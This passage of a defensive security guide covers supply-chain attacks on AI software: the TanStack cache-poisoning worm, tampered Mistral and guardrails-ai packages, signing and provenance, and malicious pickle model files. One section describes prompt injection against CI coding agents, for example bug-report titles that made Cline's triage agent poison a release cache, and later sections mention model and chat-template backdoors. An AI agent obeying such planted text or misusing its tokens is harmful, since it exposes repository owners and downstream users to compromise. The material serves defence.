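| 11:29 | The job saves a poisoned cache of 1.1 GB |
| 11:31 | The attacker empties the pull request and closes it |
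| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated change, which starts the release job |
| 19:20 | The first malicious packages reach npm |
| 19:26 | A second version of each package follows |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |
| By 21:30 | TanStack has found the cause and cleared its caches |

The attack left nothing suspicious in the main branch, and the cache stayed poisoned for almost ten hours after the pull request closed. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. Linsley considers it lucky that the malware broke the tests, since a version that didn't might have gone unnoticed for hours.

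Moving publication into its own job, as in the example above, would have kept the identity token away from the malware, but the malware would still have ended up in the packages. In a follow-up, TanStack admitted that it had been careless and said it was considering limits on who may open pull requests, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

### How the worm reached AI packages

TanStack's advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (OSV, 2026), lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. When someone installed one, the malware collected cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH keys. It also spread as a worm by looking up other packages the victim maintained and publishing infected versions of them.

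According to LiteLLM, the campaign affected more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. The PyPI packages were `mistralai`, Mistral AI's client library, and `guardrails-ai`, a tool for checking model inputs and outputs.

| Package | Malicious versions | Availability (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| `@mistralai/mistralai` (npm) | 2.2.2 to 2.2.4 | 22:45 on 11 May to 01:53 on 12 May |
| `@mistralai/mistralai-azure` and `-gcp` (npm) | 1.7.1 to 1.7.3 of each | 22:45 on 11 May to 01:53 on 12 May |
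| `mistralai` (PyPI) | 2.4.6 | From shortly after midnight until after 03:00 on 12 May |
| `guardrails-ai` (PyPI) | 0.10.1 | From about 01:00 on 12 May; researchers found it within about two hours |

The npm times come from CIRCL's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7*. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the attack to a developer's device and reports no effect on the company's infrastructure. The malware in Mistral's npm packages did not work because it looked for a file that did not exist. On Linux, the PyPI version downloaded and started a credential stealer as soon as a program imported the library.

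GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) adds that Mistral's repository has no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6. Mistral normally released the library through Trusted Publishing, so the attacker must have uploaded this version another way. It seems most likely that they used a publishing token from the developer's device, though Mistral has not confirmed this.

In its advisory, published as OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), Guardrails AI told users to return to version 0.10.0. The company found no evidence that user data had left through its systems, but it revoked all API keys for its hosted services two days later. Gurucul, citing the project's fuller account, reports that an attacker stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to start workflows in several repositories. Those workflows exposed the secrets that the attacker used to publish the package.

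The example firm's gateway would not have installed Mistral's library, because LiteLLM calls Mistral's API directly. Other parts of a company's software might have.

The worm also hit pipelines that only installed packages. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) dates the first malicious code on its self-hosted runners to 19:21, about a minute after the first upload. A minimum age for new releases would have kept the worm out. Grafana replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken but missed one. An attacker used that credential to copy all of Grafana's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay.

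Grafana has since introduced a token broker, a service that gives each job a short-lived credential for only what the job needs. It also began moving archived repositories to a separate organisation where no workflows can run. This is an easy precaution for any firm with old projects whose pipelines nobody is likely to be checking.

### What GitHub changed in 2026

GitHub has closed parts of the route that the TanStack attacker used. It changed `actions/checkout`, the standard action for fetching code (GitHub, 2026), and GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes the cache change. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports the July hold on suspicious runs, and GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) is the source for the last row.

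| Change | Date | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| `actions/checkout` version 7 refuses to fetch a fork's pull request in the riskiest workflows | 18 June | Code fetched by other commands, and workflows that start on a comment |
| Workflows that a stranger can start get read-only access to the main branch's cache | 26 June | Caches written by trusted jobs that have installed a malicious package |
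| GitHub holds suspicious runs until an owner approves them | July | Private repositories, and owners who approve without looking |
| GitHub blocks `pull_request_target` by default | Scheduled for 2 December | Private repositories, and workflows that owners explicitly allow |

The cache change matters most in TanStack's case because it takes effect without the project having to do anything. According to Main Branch, GitHub also added the `checkout` protection to older versions on 20 July, but only for workflows that follow a moving tag such as `v4`. TanStack's workflow specified version 6.0.2, so the project would have had to upgrade to get the protection. Pinned actions need regular updates for the same reason as pinned packages.

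The example firm's daily rebuild runs on a schedule, and scheduled jobs can still write to the shared cache. A malicious package in that build could poison the cache for a release later the same day. The firm can use GitHub's new `cache-mode` setting to limit each job's access, or build its releases without the cache, which is slower.

Some workflows need `pull_request_target`, for example to label pull requests from outside contributors. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* advises that such a workflow may read a contributor's code as data but must never run it. Even `npm install` counts as running it, because the code's configuration can start other programs.

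### Coding agents as pipeline users

Many projects now run coding agents in their pipelines to sort bug reports, review pull requests or write fixes. These agents read text from strangers and often hold a token for the repository. A stranger can therefore try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text so that the model follows them as if they came from its owner.

In December 2025, the security company Aikido reported that several large companies had pipelines with this weakness. One was in Google's repository for its Gemini CLI agent, and Google fixed it. In February 2026, Adnan Khan described a similar flaw in the pipeline of Cline, a coding agent. A stranger could write instructions in the title of a bug report that made the AI job sorting the reports poison the cache used for releases. Days later, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version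 of Cline.

Attackers have also used coding agents on developers' laptops. In August 2025, the malware in Nx packages used any coding agents it found on a victim's machine to search for secrets. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes how the May 2026 worm wrote itself into the settings of coding agents and editors so that it would survive the removal of the infected package.

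Better models may resist more of these instructions, but a firm can't rely on a model to refuse every time. Limits outside the model are safer:

- The agent's job gets a read-only token, no publishing rights and no write access to the cache.
- A separate job without a model turns the agent's output into a pull request, and a person reviews it.
- Only staff can start the agent. The rules that GitHub (2026) introduced in June can name the people, roles and apps that may start workflows, including its own agent, Copilot.
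- Nobody can merge a change to the pipeline's configuration without approval from a named owner.
- The job can connect only to the model provider and the repository.

An agent with read-only access to private code can still leak it if the agent can also post public comments, so the firm should separate those two abilities. The agent's model key is also at risk when the job reads strangers' text, so it needs a low spending limit or a short-lived replacement.

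Limiting outbound connections from GitHub Actions currently requires a separate tool, because GitHub says its own network firewall for Actions is still in preview and only records connections.

Reviewers should not trust a commit just because a familiar agent seems to have written it. Git lets anyone enter any author name, and the TanStack attacker used an invented "claude" identity for the malicious commit.

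### What trusted publishing removes and what it leaves

Trusted publishing leaves no stored publishing token to steal, so it would have blocked the method used in the March attack on LiteLLM. The identity tokens it uses also expire quickly, so an attacker can't keep a stolen one for a later release.

The registry still accepts uploads from anyone who controls the workflow. Linsley points out that once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code in the workflow can obtain a publishing token, and nobody reviews individual releases. The October attack on LiteLLM had the same result, though that attacker changed the pipeline openly instead of poisoning its cache.

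A project can narrow this by tying the publisher to a GitHub environment. The identity token then includes the environment's name as a claim, and the registry rejects tokens without it. A job in the environment cannot start until an approver agrees. The TanStack malware ran in a job that also installed packages, so this rule would help only if publishing were a separate job.

The firm should check that the environment is set on both GitHub and PyPI. During the Ultralytics investigation, PyPI staff noticed that a project could use a GitHub environment without configuring PyPI to require it, and that PyPI gave no warning. In that case, a job outside the environment could still publish.

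GitHub has fixed a related gap in its environment branch rules. For pull requests, these rules used to apply to the pull request's own branch, whose name its author can choose. They now apply to the code reference that actually runs, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025).

The approver's hardware key protects the login, but GitHub also accepts approvals made with an access token, which is how the October attacker approved LiteLLM's release. The firm should create an account that only approves releases, protect it with a hardware key and issue no access tokens for it.

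The npm registry can enforce the check itself. Since May 2026, projects have been able to turn on staged publishing, which holds each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This would have stopped TanStack's uploads even with a valid identity token. The firm's client library is on PyPI, so the firm has to rely on the approval in its pipeline.

An approver also needs something to check, because approving every release without looking mostly adds delay. Comparing the package's file list with the repository would have revealed the extra file in TanStack's releases, as it would have for LiteLLM's in October.

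### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can start with three searches of the workflow files:

```text
grep -rnE 'pull_request_target|workflow_run|issue_comment' .github/workflows
grep -rn 'uses:' .github/workflows | grep -vE '@[0-9a-f]{40}'
grep -rn 'id-token: write' .github/workflows
```

The first search lists workflows that a stranger may be able to start. The second lists actions that are not pinned to a commit, and the third lists workflows that can request an identity token. The searches do not cover the code inside the actions that a workflow calls. For example, TanStack's workflow did not reference a cache directly, but it called a shared setup action that apparently used one.

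OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends scanning every relevant pull request with CodeQL and zizmor, which look for unsafe workflow settings. The firm should block merges when either tool finds a serious problem.

Auditors may want to see how these checks relate to a standard. NIST's general guide to secure software development is SP 800-218, and SP 800-218A (2024) adapts it to AI models. NIST published a draft revision of the general guide in December 2025, but the table uses the practice numbers from version 1.1, on which SP 800-218A builds. The checks match the practices only approximately because NIST wrote the practices for any kind of build system.

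| Check | Expected result | Closest NIST practice |
|---|---|---|
| Read each workflow from the first search | None runs a stranger's code | PO.5, secure environments |
| Read the results of the second search | Only the repository's own actions appear | PW.4, reuse of secure software |
| Read the results of the third search | Only jobs that need an identity appear, and none of them installs packages | PS.1, protection of code |
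| Try to push a commit from a test job | GitHub refuses | PS.1, protection of code |
| Create a file on a self-hosted runner and look for it in the next job | The file is gone | PO.5, secure environments |
| Search a release job's log for a restored cache | There is none | PW.6, build settings |
| List the publishing tokens in every maintainer's registry account | There are none | PO.3, secure tools |
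| Start a release and try to approve it from the same account | GitHub refuses | PS.1, protection of code |
| List the access tokens of the approver's account | There are none | PS.1, protection of code |
| Run CodeQL and zizmor on a test branch with an unsafe trigger | The merge is blocked | PW.7, code review |
| Match every release on PyPI to a run of the publishing job | No release lacks a successful run | PS.3, release records |

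The last check would have flagged `mistralai` 2.4.6 and the last two Ultralytics versions. It would also have flagged TanStack's packages, because their release runs had failed. The firm can run this check automatically every few minutes, because PyPI's list of releases is public.

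## Signing artifacts and verifying where they came from

The example firm can match its own releases to its pipeline's records, but it can't do this for LiteLLM, vLLM or a model from Hugging Face. For those, it needs evidence that comes with the artifact (the package, image or model file). A signature links an artifact to a key or an identity. Provenance adds a signed statement of which source and pipeline produced the artifact. Neither shows that the artifact is harmless, and in two attacks in 2026 malware came with valid signatures or provenance.

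### Signing with a stored key

For a container image, the process works like this:

1. The publisher's pipeline computes the image's digest. This is the hash of a manifest, a short file that lists the hash of every layer, so one value covers several gigabytes.
2. The pipeline signs the digest with a private key and uploads the signature to the registry.
3. The publisher posts the matching public key somewhere else, such as its source repository.
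4. The user's machine downloads the image and computes the digest itself.
5. The machine checks the signature against that digest and the public key. If anybody has changed a byte in any layer, the check fails.

The publisher computes s = Sign(sk, H(m)), where m is the manifest, H is the hash function and sk is the private key. The user accepts m only if Verify(pk, H(m), s) is true, where pk is the public key. With SHA-256, the usual hash function, finding another file that matches a given hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, so attackers target the private key or the machine that uses it.

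Attackers can also try to give users the wrong public key. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to fetch the key from a specific commit, identified by its hash, so that nobody can swap the key later.

Replacing a signing key is awkward because old artifacts keep their old signatures. LiteLLM changed its key two days after the October attack, and it advises users to trust the old key only for images published before the malicious release. The verification command for the old key doesn't enforce that date, so users have to check it themselves. A firm that still runs old images should keep a list of approved digests for them instead of trusting the old key.

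### Signing without a stored key

Sigstore, an open-source project, lets a pipeline sign artifacts without keeping a key. It uses the same identity tokens as workload identity federation. Its tool for signing container images is Cosign.

1. The release job creates a new key pair in memory.
2. The job gets an identity token from its platform, such as GitHub.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes. The certificate links the public key to the identity of the workflow.
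4. The job signs the artifact's digest and throws the private key away.
5. It records the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones.

By the time a user checks the signature, the certificate has expired, so the user's software also needs a signed timestamp showing that the signing happened during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The log stores its entries in a tree of hashes, so a proof that one entry is in a log of n entries needs only about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. The user can check the proof offline.

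Publishers can also monitor the log for signatures that carry their identity but match none of their releases. But the public log reveals the names of repositories and workflows, so a firm with private code may prefer to run its own instance of Sigstore.

LiteLLM has signed its images this way since 15 November 2026. This command checks one, with placeholders for the longer values:

```bash
cosign verify \
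  --certificate-identity "<release workflow and branch>" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer "<GitHub's token issuer>" \
  ghcr.io/berriai/litellm@sha256:<digest>
```

| Argument | What it checks |
|---|---|
| `--certificate-identity` | The signer was the workflow `release.yml` in LiteLLM's repository `BerriAI/project-releaser`, running from the branch `main` |
| `--certificate-oidc-issuer` | GitHub's pipeline service, and no other identity provider, confirmed that identity |
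| The image name and digest | The signature belongs to this exact image, whatever any tag points to |

Cosign also accepts a pattern in place of an exact identity. LiteLLM advises against loose patterns because they could match a signature from another workflow or branch. An attacker who can push a temporary branch, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October, could then produce an acceptable signature without changing `main`.

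### Provenance and the SLSA levels

The certificate identifies the workflow that signed an artifact, but not everything that went into the artifact. Provenance records more of the build in a standard format, including the digests of the finished files, the build platform, the repository and commit that started the job, and the settings people passed to the job. It can also list the outside code the build used.

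That last list is often incomplete. The platform records which repository started a job, but it may not record code that a script in the job downloads from elsewhere.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how well a project protects its builds and source code. The table's first two columns, and the broad class of attack in the third, come from SLSA's *Build* page.

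| Level | What it requires | What it addresses | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing | Any attack |
| Build L1 | Provenance that shows how the package was built | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit | Forged provenance |
| Build L2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build, such as a swapped file | Interference with the build by other jobs |
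| Build L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build, such as one job altering another | Malicious source code or a malicious dependency |

"Hardened" mainly means that the platform isolates builds from each other and keeps the secrets used to sign provenance away from the build's own steps. On GitHub, a project normally reaches L2 by adding the standard attestation step, and L3 by also moving the build into a separate reusable workflow.

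Valid provenance doesn't prove that a build met L3. The poisoned cache in TanStack's release job broke the isolation that L3 requires, yet the malicious packages carried provenance with the correct repository, workflow and branch, according to SLSA (2026).

The build levels don't cover who approved the source code. Version 1.2 of the specification covers this in a separate source track, whose highest level requires two people to agree to every change.

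### Signing a model made of many files

A container image comes with a manifest, but a model is usually a folder of loose files. A model with 70 billion parameters might have 140 GB of weights in 30 files, along with its settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. If the signature covers only the weights, an attacker could change the model's behaviour by altering the other files.

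The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a signing format for this. The signing tool hashes every file in the folder and writes the names and hashes into a manifest, part of which might look like this:

```json
"resources": [
  {
    "name": "config.json",
    "algorithm": "sha256",
    "digest": "<hash>"
  },
  {
    "name": "model-00001-of-00030.safetensors",
    "algorithm": "sha256",
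    "digest": "<hash>"
  }
]
```

The tool then signs the manifest, either with a stored key or through Sigstore, and saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file, usually `model.sig`. To verify the model, the user's machine hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. By default, the check fails if any file has changed, is missing or has been added.

Hashing a 140 GB model at 1 GB per second takes about two minutes and 20 seconds. Since the files have separate hashes, four processors could finish in about 35 seconds if the disk can keep up. A firm that often starts new copies of its engine could verify the model once, when it copies the files to the storage volume, and then mount the volume read-only. Anyone who can still write to the volume could change the files after the check.

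NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, and IBM supplies a signature file with its Granite 4.0 models. Sigstore's developers maintain a Kubernetes add-on that verifies a model before the program using it starts. But many publishers don't sign their models, so the example firm may have no signature to verify when it first downloads one.

The firm can still sign the copy it has reviewed and have the engine accept only that copy. The signature would reveal any later change to the files, but it would not show who trained the model. If the signed copy already contained a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour trained into the weights and triggered by a particular input, it would still pass every later signature check.

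### Refusing artifacts at deployment

The firm can have its cluster check signatures automatically. Kubernetes can consult an admission controller, a program that accepts or refuses each new pod before it starts. Sigstore's Policy Controller does this for signed images. This policy, adapted from one that LiteLLM publishes, has placeholders for the longer values:

```yaml
kind: ClusterImagePolicy
apiVersion: policy.sigstore.dev/v1beta1
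metadata:
  name: signed-gateway-only
spec:
  authorities:
    - keyless:
        identities:
          - subject: "<release workflow and branch>"
            issuer: "<GitHub's token issuer>"
  images:
    - glob: "ghcr.io/berriai/litellm*"
```

The policy applies only in namespaces the operator has labelled for enforcement, and only to images whose names match the pattern. The same image from Docker Hub or the firm's private registry has a different name, so the firm should set the controller to refuse any image that no policy covers.

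If a policy lists several acceptable signers, a signature from any one of them is enough. LiteLLM suggests that firms still running images from late October and early November add its newer stored key to the policy, then remove it once they have upgraded. An image has to satisfy every policy that matches it, so a firm can require two signatures by writing two policies for the same images.

The firm's own serving image needs a separate policy. Adding layers to the vLLM image creates a new image with a new digest, which the vLLM developers' signature does not cover. The firm should check the base image during the build and then sign the result with its own release identity.

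Before relying on the controller, the firm should try to deploy:

- an unsigned image
- an image that a test workflow has signed
- a correctly signed image with one extra layer
- an unsigned image in a namespace without the label

The controller should refuse the first three. The fourth will probably start, which shows why few people should have permission to create namespaces or change their labels. The firm also has to decide what the cluster does with new pods when the controller is down. If the cluster refuses them all, it can't replace pods that crash, but if it accepts them all, an attacker has a reason to disable the controller. For the gateway and the engine, it seems better to run several copies of the controller and refuse new pods if every copy is down.

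Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a broader check, called a promotion gate, that also covers models, adapters and packages. An artifact must pass it before entering training, fine-tuning or deployment. Publishers sign two sets of claims and tie them to the artifact's digest. Training claims cover the data, code, settings and hardware used to produce a model. Release claims cover its identity, file format, any code it contains, scan results and the permissions it needs.

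The gate first checks the artifact's format and enforces safe loading. It then verifies any signatures and provenance, scans the files for malicious code and, if the firm has suitable tools, takes in reports of what the artifact does when it runs. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records the reasons.

Quarantine is useful because many models lack signatures. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and uses a format that can run code during loading. The gate holds the model and lists what is missing, so the team can convert it to a safer format or ask for provenance. If the model then makes unexpected network connections during an isolated trial run, the gate blocks it.

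Tan and colleagues' four-page position paper proposes this design and describes a planned evaluation, but reports no results. They plan to test the gate against a copy of the 2022 attack on PyTorch's test builds, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with deliberate backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless artifacts. Coverage will mean little without that count, because a gate that quarantined everything would score 100%.

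### What each control stops

The table compares four attacks with three controls. It assumes that the user's machine performs the checks and refuses anything that fails.

| Attack | Approved hash | Signature from the expected identity | Provenance from the expected source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief publishes with a stolen registry token | Stops it until somebody approves the new release | Stops it if the token can't also be used to sign | Stops it if the thief can't run the official pipeline |
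| An attacker hijacks the official pipeline | Stops it until somebody approves the new release | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if the provenance records what the attacker changed |
| Somebody swaps a file on a mirror | Stops it | Stops it, unless the replacement is an older signed version | Stops it, with the same exception |
| A genuine author adds malicious code | Stops it until somebody approves the new release | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

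The Axios attack of March 2026 is an example of the first row. AutoDoc Security Notes, a small security blog, points out that the attackers uploaded the malicious versions by hand with a stolen token. Those versions had no provenance, while genuine Axios releases came from a verified pipeline. A rule that refused any Axios release without provenance would have blocked them.

The exception in the third row matters for the serving engine because an attacker who controls a mirror could offer an old vLLM release with a known flaw and a valid signature. The firm therefore needs to specify the version or digest as well as the signer.

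The best-known example for the last row is the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils. A maintainer who had spent about two years gaining the project's trust released the malicious version and signed it with their own key. The signature was valid and correctly identified the maintainer. Part of the attack was in a build script that appeared only in the release archive, so comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the difference.

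### Two attacks that passed the checks

In March 2026 Dholakia and Jaff explained that LiteLLM wanted release signing to protect users if attackers stole registry credentials, altered files in a registry or moved a tag. Neither the October attack nor the one on TanStack fits that list, because both attackers were already inside the official pipeline.

The checks made the October attack harder to hide. To get a valid signature, the attacker had to change the release repository openly, which Wang calls a noisier approach. An upload from the attacker's own machine would have left no such trace in LiteLLM's systems. In TanStack's case, the provenance pointed investigators to the release workflow instead of a stolen password.

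Digests were also useful after the attack. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, the main LiteLLM image on both public registries resolved to a single malicious digest while the attack was under way. A firm could search its clusters for that digest without working out where each tag had pointed at the time.

Stricter rules might have caught both releases. The table gives the likely result of each rule.

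| Rule for accepting a release | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | TanStack packages |
|---|---|---|
| The official workflow signed it | Accepts | Accepts |
| The workflow ran from the expected repository and branch | Accepts | Accepts |
| The build fetched code only from the expected repositories | Refuses, if the record is complete | Accepts |
| The release contains only files that the source accounts for | Refuses | Refuses |
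| A named approver has signed this exact digest with a hardware key | Refuses | Refuses |

The rule on repository and branch would not have caught LiteLLM's attacker. The workflow downloaded its source from a lookalike repository, but it ran in LiteLLM's genuine release repository, so a keyless certificate would have named the genuine one. The third rule would work only if something outside the attacker's control recorded the download, because the attacker could rewrite the workflow.

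Comparing the release with its source would have exposed the malicious change, provided the check allowed for a short list of expected differences. Singh compared the source archive of LiteLLM 1.107.0 with the public code. The version tag pointed to a commit whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0. The archive matched a commit made almost two hours later, apart from five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in clean releases, and the fifth added the malicious folder to the package. A check for identical files would have rejected the clean releases too, and people would soon have learned to ignore it.

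The approver rule would have stopped both attacks if the approver's key never left its device and users' machines were set up to check for that key. Even an attacker with the owner's token could not have changed the rules on those machines. But LiteLLM dropped its own device requirement that week, so users who enforced such a rule would then have had to either reject genuine releases too or relax the rule.

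The example firm can require an approval signature for its own software, though it can't make LiteLLM add one. The release workflow signs each image. A person then compares the image's contents with the source and adds a second signature with a hardware key, and the cluster requires both signatures. For outside packages, the firm can combine signature checks with approved hashes and its seven-day wait, which helps even when a malicious release has a valid signature.

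### How many publishers sign and how many users check

Signing is common where a registry requires it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) found signatures on almost all packages in Maven Central, the main Java registry, which requires them. On PyPI, Docker Hub and Hugging Face, the share was below 2%. Automatic signing has since raised PyPI's share. PyPI reported that 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation, which is a signed statement about, for example, where a package came from.

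Verification is harder to count because it happens on the user's machine and leaves no record at the registry. A 2023 audit of PyPI's older signing system gives some indirect evidence that few users checked signatures. Developers had signed packages with 1,069 keys over three years, but users could have meaningfully verified signatures from only 36% of those keys. If many people had been checking, they would probably have complained about the rest long before the audit. PyPI stopped accepting such signatures in the same month as the audit.

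Newer signatures are easier to check, but users often have to set up the check themselves. When PyPI introduced attestations in November 2024, `pip` did not verify them during installation. According to LiteLLM, AWS has no built-in check for Cosign signatures at deployment, and Google's Binary Authorization can't verify keyless ones because it expects a public key. Customers of either cloud can use the Policy Controller on Kubernetes. Where it isn't available, they have to run `cosign verify` in their own pipeline and deploy the image by the digest they checked.

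## Checking model files before loading them

Loading a correctly signed model can still run harmful code, either from the model file or from scripts in its repository. The example firm therefore needs an intake procedure, which is a fixed set of checks on every new model before the serving engine loads it.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle, the Python format behind several flaws in serving engines' network messages, is also a common way to store models. It can save almost any Python object, which makes it convenient. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, explain, a pickle file contains instructions for a simple virtual machine built into Python. When a program loads the file, Python carries them out in order:

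1. An import instruction names a function or class, and Python fetches it.
2. Other instructions put values on a stack, a temporary list that the machine works from.
3. A call instruction runs the function with those values and puts the result on the stack.
4. A build instruction fills in the object's settings.
5. At the stop instruction, Python hands the finished object to the program.

A genuine model file might name a function that turns stored bytes into a table of numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands. The command runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the file, before the program has a model to inspect.

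Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. They also found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle models had at least one file that the loader would refuse. Some libraries, such as the text-processing library Flair, turn the restriction off so that their models load. The firm should check whether its own libraries do this.

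Other formats can be dangerous too. Nabeel and Starov warn in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2025) that a model for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, can misuse the framework's legitimate functions, and that hub scanners miss some of these cases. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), researchers reproduced attacks through seven published flaws in Keras, a related framework, and one in PyTorch. They also bypassed Keras's safe mode with a layer that loads a second model from elsewhere. Some of the attacks ran only when the model processed an input, so a model that loads without incident may still be malicious.

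### Scripts that come with a model

Some models need their own Python code because the standard libraries don't support their design. If a user sets `trust_remote_code`, Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads scripts from the model's repository and runs them with the user's permissions. The `--trust-remote-code` flag in vLLM's GPU examples allows the same thing.

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. Almost two thirds of those with custom code were text-generation models, the kind the example firm serves.

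Scanners for model files are little help with these scripts. Siddiq and colleagues ran four common scanners on the repositories, and none flagged anything in the code that would run during loading. General code checkers produced many findings, but most were trivial. For example, 78% of the findings from one checker, Bandit, were uses of `assert`, which programmers use to check their assumptions.

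The firm should first try starting the model without the flag, because vLLM has built-in support for many designs. If the model does need its own code, a developer should read every script and keep the reviewed copy with the weights. vLLM has separate settings for the revisions of the weights, the tokenizer and the code, since the code can come from a different repository. If the firm pins only the weights, the code can still change.

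### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, and the rest of the file contains the numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a loader only has to read the header and copy the numbers into memory. According to Kellas and colleagues, independent security audits have examined the format.

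This protects only the weights. A repository may still contain an old pickle copy of the model, and some loaders fall back to it if they can't find a safetensors file. The table lists what else the firm has to check.

| File | What an attacker could do with it | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights, often `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth` | Run code during loading | Refuse or convert them |
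| Safetensors weights | Exploit a flaw in the program that reads them | Keep the loader up to date |
| Python scripts | Run code during loading, if the user allows it | Remove them, or review and pin them |
| Tokenizer files | Change the text that the model receives | Compare them with the original publisher's files |
| Chat template | Add hidden instructions to a conversation | Read it and supply a reviewed copy |
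| Keras or TensorFlow model | Read or write files, or contact a server | Refuse it, or test both loading and answering |

A chat template is a short piece of code that combines the messages in a conversation into the single text that the model reads. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, stores the template inside the model file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that inference engines load the template automatically and that anyone can change it with standard file-editing tools, without retraining the model. A firm that uses a GGUF file should therefore extract and read the template.

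### How common pickle and malicious models are

Pickle is still widespread, but seems to be much less common in new models. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found that 9.3% used pickle, including some with models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

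Only the earlier study included old repositories, so the difference between the two figures does not measure a fall over one year. Qin and colleagues also checked whether suspected files used pickle, but this probably explains little of the difference, since they ruled out only 580 of 10,125 files.

Malicious files are rare. The Keras study loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025, and 23 were malicious, about three in 10,000. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about four in 10,000 there. One of them opened a reverse shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. That model had been online for three days and had 108 downloads.

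Both studies ran the models and watched their behavior, so they would have missed code that stayed inactive during the test. The earlier study also left out almost 11,000 files because they needed software the researchers had not installed.

### How often scanners are wrong

Most scanners read a pickle file without running it and check the functions it names against a list. The table combines two tests. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, many of them from earlier research. Ali and Case used the 41 malicious models they had found on Hugging Face.

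| Scanner | Harmless models wrongly flagged (Qin and colleagues) | Malicious models missed (Qin and colleagues) | Malicious models missed (Ali and Case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 71% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 44% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 20% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | 7% |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | Not tested |

The scanners did far worse on recent uploads than on the research collection. This may be partly because Qin and colleagues left out files a scanner could not read, which for ModelScan was about a fifth of the collection. Attackers can also test their files against public scanners before uploading them. The true miss rates could be even higher, because Ali and Case could count only the malicious models that their own tool, ModelShield, detected.

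Attackers can get past a list of forbidden functions by using an equivalent function that is not on the list, or by having the model load a second file later. They can also pack the pickle data in an archive that PyTorch opens but the scanner doesn't. Qin and colleagues tried seven published examples of this last method, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not scan any of them.

False alarms are common because harmless models use some of the same functions as malware. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in the sample "unsafe", but the researchers judged them all harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a standard Python function to look up part of the model. Fickling flags nearly everything because its default settings allow only a few basic types.

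Because malicious files are so rare, even a scanner with a modest false-alarm rate will flag mostly harmless files. If four in every 10,000 files are malicious, a scanner that wrongly flags 28.7% of harmless files would raise about 2,870 false alarms for every 10,000 files scanned and catch at most four malicious ones. This is a serious problem for a hub, but a firm that adds one model a month can refuse any file the scanner flags or have someone investigate it.

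Newer tools examine how a model uses a function. DITTO traces a pickle file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then has a language model judge the result. It takes about four seconds per file, but its accuracy depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, all of them demonstrations that did no real damage, such as printing a message. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker might also hide instructions to the language model in the file, although DITTO caught the one such attempt its paper describes.

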